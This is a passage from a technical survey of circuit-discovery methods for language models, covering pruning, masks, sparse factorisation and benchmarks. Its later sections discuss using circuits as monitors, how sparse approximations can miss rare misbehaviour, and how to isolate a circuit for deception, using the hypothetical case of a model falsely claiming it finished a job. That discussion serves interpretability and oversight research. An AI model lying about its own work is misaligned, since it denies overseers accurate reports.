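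Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours on eight models with up to 4 billion weights. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the circuits were smaller than those the best search found on unchanged weights, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same rounds without retraining gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so the gain comes from changing the model rather than from a better search.

This makes it doubtful whether the circuit still describes the original model. Senthil Kumar trained the adapter to match the original's full predictions, because rewarding only correct answers would let the adapter relearn the task through any connections left after pruning. The condensed circuit gave the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test examples. In 10 of the 11 settings where a comparison was possible, it also predicted the original's mistakes better than an equally small circuit from the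 unchanged weights.

The most direct check used indirect object identification, a task in which a model has to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out by hand how GPT-2 does this and assigned roles to 26 attention heads. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, of which 17 have a role in that account and 7 do not. An ordinary search at matched accuracy returned 61 heads, including 36 without a known role. Condensation therefore kept a large part of the known mechanism and far fewer other heads, but it dropped some of the backup heads that take over when the main ones fail. Anyone using such a circuit as a monitor would want to know about those backups. Condensation raised perplexity on unseen text by a median of 9%.

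### Splitting each matrix into two sparse ones

A dense matrix can hide sparse structure. Every entry of the matrix on the left below is nonzero, but the matrix is exactly the product of two others that are half empty:

```
1  1  1  1       1  0  1  0       1  1  0  0
1 -1  1 -1   =   0  1  0  1   ×   1 -1  0  0
1  1 -1 -1       1  0 -1  0       0  0  1  1
1 -1 -1  1       0  1  0 -1       0  0  1 -1
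```

In the dense form, every input affects every output. The factored form adds four units between them, each connected to only two inputs and two outputs. The top unit, for example, adds inputs 1 and 3 and passes the sum to outputs 1 and 2. Someone studying that unit has four connections to examine.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for such factors in trained models. Real weight matrices don't split so neatly, so they settle for an approximation. Given a matrix *W* and a limit *K* on the number of nonzero weights, they look for sparse matrices *A* and *B* that minimise

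average of ‖*hW* − *hAB*‖², with at most *K* nonzero weights in *A* and *B* together

where *h* is the matrix's input on a sample of real text. Finding the best solution is computationally intractable. Their program instead holds *B* fixed while it improves *A*, then holds *A* fixed while it improves *B*, and each time cuts the factor back to its largest weights. Researchers can then ablate the units in between and test them as they would neurons.

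The method's main attraction is that it needs little data. When replacing one MLP matrix in GPT-2, it reached a low error with a few thousand tokens of text, whereas a transcoder needed about a million. With replacements of equal quality, its circuits for four tasks also had fewer connections than circuits built from transcoder features. Yan and colleagues tested whether factoring alone would explain this by splitting the same matrix into dense factors that reproduce it exactly. Circuits built from the dense factors needed more connections, so the zeros in the sparse factors do help make the circuits smaller.

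Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 was harder because small errors add up from layer to layer, and the loss was 3.90. Training the nonzero weights further, with the zeros held in place, lowered it to 3.44. Yan and colleagues trained a model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, and it reached 3.45 using 2.9 billion tokens, about 140 times as many as the further training used.

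That comparison is less favourable than it looks. Both models keep about 32% of the weights in these matrices, whereas the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues keep 0.1%. Yan and colleagues also switched off activation sparsity in the model they trained from scratch. The result shows that factoring can match sparse training at a moderate level of sparsity, but does not show whether it could reach the level at which Gao and colleagues could read whole circuits by hand. There is also little evidence so far that the new units are readable. Of six units that ranked highly on a task about comparing numbers, four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements.

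It is also uncertain how well the method scales, because Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix in the largest model they studied, Qwen3.5-27B. The factors are not unique, so a different text sample or starting point can give different units for the same matrix. Yan and colleagues therefore present their circuits as explanations tied to a task and a procedure, not as the model's one true mechanism.

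They also tried a version that uses no text and only makes *AB* as close to *W* as possible. When the factors had a quarter as many nonzero weights as the original matrix, this version approximated the matrix better than the version that uses text, with a relative error of 0.366 against 0.415, but it harmed the model's predictions more. Some of the weights it preserved apply to inputs that the model rarely receives.

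### Large weights that do nothing useful

If many weights hardly matter in practice, it may be possible to delete them and interpret what remains. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this at Anthropic on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. Its neurons were hard to interpret, so the researchers replaced its MLP layer with a 4,096-feature transcoder.

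Turner and colleagues studied virtual weights, which describe the direct effect of one unit on another through the residual stream. If one unit writes to the stream along a direction *u* and another reads from it along a direction *v*, the virtual weight between them is the dot product *u* · *v*. The model has 4,096 possible input tokens and as many possible outputs, so there are 16.8 million virtual weights between inputs and outputs. Only about 2.1 million real weights determine all of these. Because the stream has just 256 channels, the virtual weights can't all vary independently, and adjusting a useful connection also changes others that aren't useful. This is the same interference as between the stored colours in the earlier example, except that it occurs between connections. They call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

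One such weight appears in an example where the model must complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The correct token after "IN" is "E", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. A researcher who ranked connections by size would therefore start with one that is noise.

To find out which connections matter, Turner and colleagues measured two properties. A weight's *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. They estimate it as

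effectiveness = ½ · average of Varₚ(*a*)

where *a* lists what the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and the variance uses the model's predicted probabilities *p*. If the weight adds an amount *w* to the score of a single token with probability *p*, the variance is *w*² · *p*(1 − *p*). So a weight of 5 that favours a token with a probability of one in a million contributes about 0.0000125. A weight of 1 that favours a token with a probability of one half contributes 0.125, or 10,000 times as much. The large weight has almost no effect because other parts of the model have already ruled its token out.

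A weight's *helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove it. A weight whose removal lowers the loss is harmful. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", and its small effect is harmful. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, both of which make sense after "IN".

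Large weights can also cancel each other out. One feature is active mainly on new lines in program code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position also affects the feature through attention, which almost exactly cancels the effect of those weights. The useful connections are smaller and mostly negative, and they keep the feature inactive on other kinds of blank space. Size isn't always misleading, though, since the largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text do favour Chinese characters and punctuation.

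Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, so the model gave the correct token about 1% less probability on average. Removing 85% raised it by a little under 0.1 nats. Pruning by size raised the loss far more at every level.

The result is still far from sparse. Writing out every virtual weight expands the model from 2.9 million weights to about 331 million, so removing 85% leaves about 50 million. Cutting down to the original 2.9 million badly damages the predictions. A better way of ranking the weights would not help much, because in a random sample 47.6% of them were helpful on average. Even the clearly helpful virtual weights outnumber the weights in the original model.

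Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% for 99%. The smaller set would still contain about 8 million weights for a one-layer model, and removing all the others together might do more damage than measuring each weight separately suggests. The researchers conclude that the problem lies in the units they chose, and that the same model might look sparse if described in terms of units such as languages or parts of speech instead of single tokens.

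One could also force the connections between features to be sparse while learning the features. The post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a method in which two features are either connected or not, so nobody has to choose a threshold afterwards.

### Learning the parts of the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for better units in the weights themselves by learning a set of components that add up to the original weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) adds the conditions that each component should be simple and that any given input should need as few components as possible.

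Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this to a 4-layer language model with 67 million weights. Each of their components belongs to one weight matrix and does a single thing, measuring the input along one direction and writing a proportional amount along another:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙᵀ

A second network learns to predict which components the model needs for each token. During training, the program switches the others partly or wholly off, both at random and in the most damaging combinations it can find, and penalises any change in the model's output.

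The program ended up with about 10,000 components in use across the model, and the model needs 205 of them on average to process a token. Unlike in a weight-sparse model, each component may still connect to every channel. The advantage of this kind of sparsity is that a component can span parts of the model that the original design separates. In the attention layers, components usually span several heads, which suits computations that no single head performs.

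With all its components switched on, the decomposed model had a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the supposedly necessary components switched on for each token, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original had reached after roughly a tenth of its training. So the list of necessary components omits a good deal of what the model learned.

Bushnaq and colleagues found most components easy to interpret, but this may not hold for larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), components from the same method scored close to chance on interpretability in large models, even under a more favourable definition of when a component is active. When Yan and colleagues used the method to replace a single matrix, it never became accurate enough to compare with their own method, and they had to change its training objective.

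### Choosing a method

| Method | What becomes sparse | Largest model | What the circuit describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | Weights of a second model | 4 layers | The second model, with links to the original |
| Sparse attention | Edges between tokens | 7 billion weights | The retrained model |
| Circuit condensation | Connections used for one behaviour | 4 billion weights | The model with its adapter |
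| Sparse Weight Decomposition | Two factors of each matrix | 124 million weights (one matrix at 27 billion) | A close approximation |
| Pruning virtual weights | Direct effects between units | 2.9 million weights | The original, with its MLP layer approximated |
| Parameter decomposition | Components used per token | 67 million weights | The original weights, in parts |

Bridges are the only method here that connects a dense model to circuits as fine-grained as the one for quotation marks. They also need the most compute for what they cover, and only two experiments support them. If a researcher mainly wants to know where information moves in a model of practical size, sparse attention has better evidence and needs little enough compute to be practical. Condensation suits someone who can already name the behaviour and wants a circuit small enough to test exhaustively. Sparse attention and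 condensation both change the model, so a developer would have to either deploy the retrained version or show that the circuit holds for the original.

Sparse Weight Decomposition is useful when data or computing power is limited, or for examining a single matrix in a very large model. Parameter decomposition is probably the most faithful to the original weights, since its components must add up to them, but researchers have not yet shown that it works well at scale.

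Most of these methods aim to preserve predictions on ordinary text, so they can miss rare misbehaviour. If a harmful behaviour affects one token in a million, a sparse version that lost it completely, adding 10 nats of loss each time, would raise the average loss by only 0.00001 nats. That is too small to notice next to the differences reported above. Yan and colleagues warn that their tests don't guarantee coverage of rare cases that matter for safety. Fitting the sparse version to examples of the behaviour would help. Condensation already does this, but it requires pairs of prompts that differ in a single correct token, and few kinds of misaligned output come in that form.

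## Pruning a model down to the circuit for one behaviour

A weight-sparse model and the sparse version of a dense model both still do many things at once. Gao and colleagues isolate the circuit for a single behaviour in five steps. They turn the behaviour into a task with a measurable loss, choose which units to remove, choose what replaces a removed unit, learn which units to keep, and stop when the loss reaches a fixed target.

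### Turning a behaviour into a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in Python. In each one the model has to choose between two next tokens, and a detail earlier in the code determines which is right. Five of them are:

| Task | Detail that matters | Possible next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string | Type of the opening quotation mark | `")` or `')` |
| Close a list | Whether the list is nested | `]` or `]]` |
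| Use a variable | Whether it began as a set or a string | `.add` or `+=` |
| Continue a loop | Whether it is a `for` or a `while` loop | `in` or `:` |
| Choose a loop's range | Whether it has one or two variables | `range` or `enumerate` |

The prompts come in pairs with opposite answers. For the first task, one pair might be `print("hello` and `print('hello`. A circuit that always favours the same token, such as the more common one, gets one prompt in each pair wrong.

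Each answer also has to be a single token. The tokenizer can merge a lone quotation mark with neighbouring characters in the code in many ways, so Gao and colleagues use a quotation mark together with a parenthesis, which always forms its own token.

The task loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability of the right token. Guessing evenly between the two tokens gives a loss of 0.69. The usual target is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86.

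### Choosing the units and their replacements

Pruning keeps or removes each node, down to a single neuron or attention channel, the same way across all prompts and token positions. A query channel is usually useless without the matching key channel, so each pair adds two nodes to a circuit. Gao and colleagues write that they should have made one decision for both.

They would also have preferred to prune edges directly, but chose nodes because the computation is simpler. A dense network with 10,000 nodes could have up to about 50 million edges. In a weight-sparse model, pruning nodes removes most of the need to prune edges, because few nonzero weights connect the remaining nodes.

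Gao and colleagues replace a removed node's activation with its average (mean ablation), but most work on dense models uses activation patching instead. The researcher runs the model on the other prompt of the pair and replaces the node's activation with the one from that run. For example, if the original prompt has a double quotation mark, a removed node takes the value it would have had for a single one. Patching therefore gives the model misleading information about the prompt, while mean ablation only removes information.

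Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, favour patching because replacing activations with zeros or averages can put a network into states it doesn't normally enter. Pruning in those states might create a new way of doing the task instead of uncovering the one the model uses. Gao and colleagues reply that unnatural states should hurt performance much more often than they help.

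Gao and colleagues object that patching overlooks whatever the two prompts share. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts of a pair use the same variable name, which the model must copy forward to look up the variable's type. Patching replaces the name with itself, so the circuit can omit the copying step without affecting the loss. In early experiments, patching made good scores much easier to reach, but they found the resulting circuits unsatisfying. Mean ablation comes closer to isolating everything the task needs, because patching isolates only what makes the model treat the two prompts differently.

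### Learning the mask

Even 50 nodes allow about a quadrillion possible masks, so the program can't try them all. It gives each node *i* a number *s*ᵢ between −1 and 1, and a step function turns this number into a decision:

*m*ᵢ = 1 (keep) if *s*ᵢ > 0, otherwise *m*ᵢ = 0 (remove)

The model's weights stay fixed. The program adjusts only the *s*ᵢ, to minimise

task loss + *c* · (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ)

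The sum in brackets is the number of nodes kept, and *c* is the penalty for each one. A typical starting value is *c* = 0.0001, so removing a node lowers the total only if it raises the task loss by less than 0.0001. For example, if removing a node raises the loss by 0.00004, the total falls by 0.00006 and the node should go. With this value of *c*, a circuit of 100 nodes adds 0.01 to the total, while one of 10,000 nodes adds 1, which is more than the loss from guessing.

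Gradient descent can't work on the step function directly, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. The program therefore uses the real step only when it computes a prediction, so every node is fully in or fully out. When it passes the error back, it uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve, the sigmoid σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). That slope is σ(*s*) · (1 − σ(*s*)), which is 0.25 at *s* = 0 and about 0.20 at −1 and 1. Without the limits on *s*, a node's *s* could drift to a value such as −10, where the slope is below 0.00005, and it would be very hard to bring back.

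With mean ablation, the effect of a small change in a node's mask value is

∂loss/∂*m* = (*x* − average of *x*) · ∂loss/∂*x*

where *x* is the node's activation. If this comes to −0.003, removing the node should raise the loss by roughly 0.003. That is more than the price of 0.0001, so the program increases *s*. If it comes to −0.00002, the program lowers *s*, and the node drops out when *s* reaches zero. The program continues to compute this for removed nodes, so a node can return if other removals make it necessary.

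The values of *s* typically start close to 0.1, so the first mask keeps everything. Each training step uses 64 pairs of prompts.

### From a mask to a finished circuit

Training the mask rarely ends exactly at the target loss. The program therefore searches for the smallest number of nodes that meets the target by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes. If 400 nodes meet the target and 200 don't, it tries 300, and then 250 or 350. The final size can be quite different from the size at the end of training.

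Pruned models are also often badly calibrated, meaning their confidence doesn't match their accuracy. The program corrects for this by scaling and shifting the model's output scores before measuring the loss. Suppose a circuit always scores the right token higher than the wrong one, but by only 0.5. Its probability for the right token is 0.62 and its loss is 0.47, far above the target. Multiplying the scores by 4 raises the probability to 0.88 and lowers the loss to 0.13, so the circuit meets the target without any change inside it. Gao and colleagues are unsure whether this step is justified in general. It is reasonable for testing whether the circuit contains the right information, but the rescaled circuit no longer shows how confident the full model is.

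Pruning has many settings, including the penalty for each node kept, and poor settings give poor circuits. Gao and colleagues use an automatic tuner that tries eight combinations of settings at a time and uses the results to choose the next eight. It does this 32 times, so each task takes 256 pruning runs per model, or 5,120 for all 20 tasks. The first results are generally poor and the last ones much better, so a large circuit may be due to a weak search rather than a complicated behaviour.

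The program usually leaves in a few nodes that hardly affect the loss, and the researchers removed these by hand from the circuits they studied closely. They spent about a day on each of three circuits, including interpreting it.

In the circuit for closing lists, the researchers also merged nodes that seemed redundant. Two attention layers write closely correlated values to the same residual channel, so they deleted the second layer's contribution and scaled up the first. They checked that the second value was predictable from the first. Across ordinary training text, setting the second value to zero raised the loss by 0.004, while computing it from the first raised the loss by only 0.0007. They warn that rescaling nodes freely could hide superposition, because one merged node might stand for several that do slightly different things.

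### Testing or scoring edges in dense models

Researchers were looking for circuits in dense models well before weight-sparse training. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated a search that people had been doing by hand. Its method, ACDC, treats attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and prunes the edges between them, working backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the value with the one from a contrasting prompt and measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. If they move by less than a threshold, it removes the edge permanently.

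One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

Because ACDC tests edges one at a time, its result can depend on the order in which it tests them. If two heads do the same job, removing the first is harmless, but the second then becomes essential. Conmy and colleagues observed this order effect in one of their experiments. The number of tests also grows with the number of edges, and CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, has 3.88 million edges even at this coarse level.

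Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids the separate tests by estimating the effect of every removal at once:

change in loss ≈ (replacement value − original value) · ∂loss/∂(original value)

The program runs the model once on each prompt, passes the error back once, and keeps the edges with the highest scores. Apart from their sign, these scores are the same quantity that guides mask learning. Mask learning recomputes them after every change to the mask, while EAP computes them only once, in the intact model, so EAP can miss units that matter only in combination.

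*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) shows this for indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. Some heads in GPT-2 copy a name to the output, and S-inhibition heads stop them from copying the wrong one. The S-inhibition heads are essential, but they work through other heads and get low scores individually. EAP left some of them out when it had to return a small circuit.

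A single gradient can also give a misleading estimate because a network's response is curved. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the replacement value and the original. EAP with this change is called EAP-IG. A newer method, RelP, holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their current values, so the backward pass runs through a purely linear network. RelP needs only one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten when the two were compared.

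Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used RelP to score individual neurons in Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights. The model had to choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parent is" and "The parents are". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce its preference almost perfectly, and ablating them removed almost all of it. This is a small circuit for an unmodified dense model. However, unlike Gao and colleagues, they count the same neuron separately at each token position, and their circuits contain only MLP neurons.

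Gao and colleagues found that learned masks gave much smaller circuits in weight-sparse models than simple attribution scores did at every target loss. They did not compare their masks with RelP.

### Learned masks in dense models

Learned masks also predate weight-sparse models. Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced subnetwork probing in 2021. It learns a mask that keeps the parts of a model a simple classifier needs to read linguistic information from it. Conmy and colleagues adapted the method by dropping the classifier, training the mask to match the full model's predictions, and replacing removed parts with patched values. Their version did about as well as ACDC overall at recovering circuits people had found by hand, though ACDC did better on three of the five tasks.

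Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, learned masks for edges. Normally a layer reads the sum of everything that earlier layers have written, so a program can't switch off a single contribution. Edge Pruning stores each contribution separately and mixes the original and patched values:

input to node *i* = sum over earlier nodes *j* of [*z*ⱼᵢ · *y*ⱼ + (1 − *z*ⱼᵢ) · *ỹ*ⱼ]

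Here *y*ⱼ is the output of node *j*, *ỹ*ⱼ is its output on the contrasting prompt, and *z*ⱼᵢ is the mask for the edge between nodes *j* and *i*. During training, each mask can take values between 0 and 1, using the random gates of Louizos and colleagues. The program rounds each mask to 0 or 1 at the end. Very small circuits were hard to reach with edge masks alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues added masks for whole nodes, each of which removes many edges at once.

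On a version of indirect object identification with 30 sentence patterns, the method found a circuit that matched the full model as well as the next best method's circuit did, with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also worked on CodeLlama-13B, where 0.04% of the edges (about 1,500) were enough to evaluate expressions made of true and false values. However, storing every contribution takes a lot of memory, and training is slow.

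Gu and colleagues made Edge Pruning faster by first running EAP with a generous threshold, then running Edge Pruning on what was left. For circuits of the same size in GPT-2, the hybrid took 1,579 seconds and Edge Pruning alone took 2,921. Accuracy was 75.9% with the hybrid, 77.2% with Edge Pruning alone and 69.8% with EAP alone, which took 4 seconds. The hybrid also kept the S-inhibition heads. Gu and colleagues tested it on only one task and one small model.

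Haider and colleagues returned to pruning nodes, but at several scales at once. Their program learns masks for whole attention and MLP layers, for heads, and for single neurons. Removing a layer also removes everything inside it. On indirect object identification, the program removed half of GPT-2's MLP layers and 76% of its heads, and the pruned model still chose the right name 95.8% of the time. The model pruned with Edge Pruning kept every MLP layer and was right 95.2% of the time. The new method took about 6 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 46 minutes and 33 gigabytes for Edge Pruning, and it could prune Llama 3.1 on a single GPU.

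Part of this gain comes from matching the full model's predictions less closely. On the same task, the KL divergence from those predictions was 0.466, compared with 0.169 for Edge Pruning. Haider and colleagues also point out that their masks show which nodes matter but not which of them exchange information.

The comparison below shows what each method removes and how long it takes on GPT-2. The times come from two sets of experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

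| Method | What it removes | How it chooses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Edges | Tests each one in turn | Grows with the number of edges |
| EAP | Edges | Scores all of them once | 4 to 21 seconds |
| Subnetwork probing | Heads and MLP layers | Learns a mask | Not compared |
| Edge Pruning | Edges | Learns a mask | 46 to 49 minutes |
| Hybrid | Edges | Scores them, then learns a mask | 26 minutes |
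| Multi-granular pruning | Layers, heads and neurons | Learns masks at every scale | 6 minutes |

DiscoGP, a method from 2025, removes both edges and individual weights. *CircuitTree* (2026) notes that most methods prune only one or the other. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes an unusual extra term in DiscoGP's training loss that pushes the rest of the network, outside the circuit, towards random guessing on the task. The term penalises masks that leave a working backup outside the circuit. This penalty would be valuable to anyone who wanted to monitor or disable a behaviour.

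DiscoGP's performance depends on the measure. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) credits it with the best reported results and concludes that methods that learn a mask tend to beat simpler searches. In the tests of Haider and colleagues, its circuit for indirect object identification was right 93.1% of the time but did not reproduce the full model's predictions, with a KL divergence of 6.687. DiscoGP replaces removed parts with zeros instead of patched values, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

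All these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to remove edges, so that what it learns on one behaviour carries over to the next. With no further training, the agent recovered circuits for the 12 behaviours it had trained on and for others it had not seen. If this also works for fine-grained nodes, it could avoid many of the thousands of runs that Gao and colleagues need.

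### Results on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests methods on four dense models, the largest of which is Llama 3.1. The tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. For each method, the benchmark takes circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and replaces everything outside them with values from a contrasting prompt. It then computes

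faithfulness = (*L*(circuit) − *L*(nothing)) / (*L*(full model) − *L*(nothing))

where *L* is how far the right answer's score is ahead of the contrasting answer's, and "nothing" means that every part of the model has patched values. Suppose that the full model puts the right answer ahead by 4, and that with everything patched it falls behind by 4. A circuit that puts it ahead by 2 then has a faithfulness of 6/8, or 0.75.

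The benchmark summarises the nine values in two ways. The circuit-model distance measures how far faithfulness is from 1 across the sizes, so lower is better. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better, and a circuit can raise its ratio by preferring the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, suggest using the distance to explain how a model produces a behaviour, including an undesirable one. The ratio is more useful for finding parts that help the model do well.

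Their results for circuit-model distance include:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen 2.5 | Colours, Qwen 2.5 | Harder science, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| EAP with averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| EAP with patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
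| Combined methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Better edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | – |

"Names" is indirect object identification. The two forms of EAP-IG average gradients over different inputs and over different activations.

On GPT-2, changing the replacement value from an average to a patched one matters far more than any later refinement, partly because the benchmark uses patched values, so a search with averages optimises for a different test. On the harder science questions, more elaborate versions of EAP do worse than the basic one. Good results on the names task are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on more complicated behaviour.

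The "combined methods" entry averages the scores of three kinds of EAP with those of a version of Edge Pruning that starts from EAP-IG scores. It also had the highest performance ratio on GPT-2, at 2.43. It is the only entry in the table with a learned mask, so the table provides little evidence on whether masks or attribution scores are better in general. Arora and colleagues later found that RelP was the best attribution method on the benchmark.

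The last row comes from Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, who kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they used them to choose edges. On the names task in GPT-2, 9.1% of edges had positive scores on some samples of the data and negative scores on others, so one of their techniques discards such edges. Another ensures that the circuit contains enough edges with positive scores. They also used integer programming to find the connected set of edges with the highest total score. This raised the total considerably but made the circuits only slightly more faithful, which suggests that the scores themselves are now the limiting factor.

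Low distances also don't guarantee that a method has found the right mechanism. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), the worse of two circuits got the better result on a common faithfulness score in 13% to 24% of comparisons, depending on the search method.

### Behaviours that no single token marks

Pruning can only find what the task measures. Conmy and colleagues recommend choosing clearly defined behaviours, because a vague one gives a mixture of circuits that is harder to interpret. Even on a clearly defined task, a model may use more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard methods return one circuit per dataset, which assumes that the model always does the task in the same way. If a model sometimes deceives by leaving out a fact and sometimes by inventing one, pruning on a dataset that contains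 both could give a circuit that describes neither well.

The need for contrasting prompts is another obstacle. *CircuitKIT* (2026) gives the difficulty of constructing them as the main reason researchers keep returning to a few standard tasks, and provides templates that turn existing datasets into pairs. Templates work for multiple-choice questions, which already include the two answers. Arora and colleagues note that for many interesting behaviours, nobody may know what the contrast should be. They also ran RelP without pairs, comparing each activation with zero, and it still found small circuits. But they measured success with the same singular and plural verbs as before, so they still needed two tokens to compare.

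Deception usually has no such tokens. Measuring the loss over a whole deceptive answer could let the program remove the part of the model responsible for the deception and still meet the target. Suppose the answer has 200 tokens and only five of them make it deceptive. If a pruned model has a loss of 1 nat on each of those five but reproduces everything else perfectly, the average loss is only 0.025, well below a target of 0.15. The circuit would also have to keep everything the model needs to write fluent English, so it would be large and mostly irrelevant to the deception.

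Pruning can also misrepresent rare behaviour. If a model lies in one case out of ten, treating the lie as the right answer gives a starting loss of about 2.3. Mask learning and rescaling might lower that to 0.15 by finding a part of the model that is much more likely to lie than the full model. For misbehaviour, it is safer to match the full model's predictions, as ACDC and Edge Pruning do, than to reward the bad answer. The examples still need to include enough lies to affect how closely the predictions match.

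A more practical approach is to reduce deception to a one-word answer. A researcher could ask a model whether it finished a job that it had left undone, so that "No" is honest and "Yes" is a lie. The circuit would then depend on the contrasting prompt. If the job is finished in that prompt, a model that lies would answer "Yes" to both, leaving no difference in output for pruning to use. If the job is unfinished in both prompts but only the first gives the model a reason to lie, the answers differ, and patching should isolate the parts that respond to that reason. It would leave out whatever the model uses to keep track of the unfinished job, since that is the same in both prompts. The result would be a circuit for one kind of one-word lie, and researchers would still have to find out whether a lie in the middle of a long answer uses the same nodes.

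## Reading a pruned circuit and predicting where it fails

Learning a mask leaves a short list of nodes and edges, but researchers still have to work out what they do. Gao and colleagues did this by hand for three tasks: closing a string, closing a list, and using a variable according to its type. They chose these circuits because they looked simple, so the results are closer to a best case than an average one. They described each important node in words, then checked the descriptions by changing activations and seeing how the output changed.

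According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the string circuit comes from an older model with 118 million weights, counting the zeros, and the other two circuits come from a model with 475 million.

### Closing a string

Take the prompt `print("hello world` and suppose that each word is one token. The right next token is `")`.

The paper's text describes the circuit's two signals, a quote detector and a quote-type classifier, as neurons, but in Gao and colleagues' diagram they are residual channels, and two neurons in the first MLP layer write to them. The nine edges are:

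| From | To | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| The channels that mark `("` and `('` | One neuron each | 2 |
| The two neurons | Quote detector and quote-type classifier | 4 |
| Quote detector | Key of a head in layer 10 | 1 |
| Quote-type classifier | Value of the same head | 1 |
| Value | The channel that decides the closing mark | 1 |

The 12 nodes are the two neurons, the head's query, key and value, and seven reads from or writes to residual channels.

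The model processes the prompt like this:

1. `print` contains no quotation mark, so both neurons stay quiet and the detector is near zero.
2. `("` raises the channel for double marks, which activates the double-mark neuron. This neuron raises both the detector and the classifier. If the token were `('`, the other neuron would raise the detector and lower the classifier.
3. `hello` leaves both signals near zero, as `print` did.
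4. `world` is the last token, and here the head in layer 10 copies the type forward from the opening mark.

To illustrate the last step with invented numbers, suppose the query is 4, and the key is 2 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying query by key gives scores of 0, 8, 0 and 0. The softmax turns each score *s* into a share proportional to e^*s*, so the opening mark gets 2,981/2,984, or 99.9%, of the attention. If it is a double mark, with a value of +1, the head writes almost exactly +1 and the model predicts `")`. A single mark would have a value of −1. With 100 more words in the string, the opening mark would still get 96.7% of the attention.

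The query seems to be roughly the same at every token. To test this, Gao and colleagues held it constant across ordinary training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. A constant value therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the query's effect on the loss.

On ordinary code outside the task, the channel that decides the closing quote mark is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings. It was picked as an especially clear example, and not every node in the circuit is this tidy.

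The circuit's nine edges don't fully explain that pattern. With a constant query, the head should keep attending to the opening mark after the string has closed, so other connections presumably bring the channel back to zero. The two neurons, the query–key channel and the value channel have 41 edges in total, which leaves 32 candidates outside the circuit.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined some of the others. They set a single weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python function to identify those places. Then they restored the weight only where the function applied. A score near 1 means this undid nearly all the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else undid almost none. The double-mark neuron has four incoming weights. The one in the circuit scored 0.99, and another, which matters for marks in dictionaries and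 after colons, scored 1.00. The neuron therefore detects double marks in several settings, and the string task uses only one of them.

### Counting how deeply a list is nested

In the second task, the model must close a flat list with `]` and a nested one with `]]`. Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" that it does this in three steps.

First, each `[` raises three residual channels, which act as bracket detectors.

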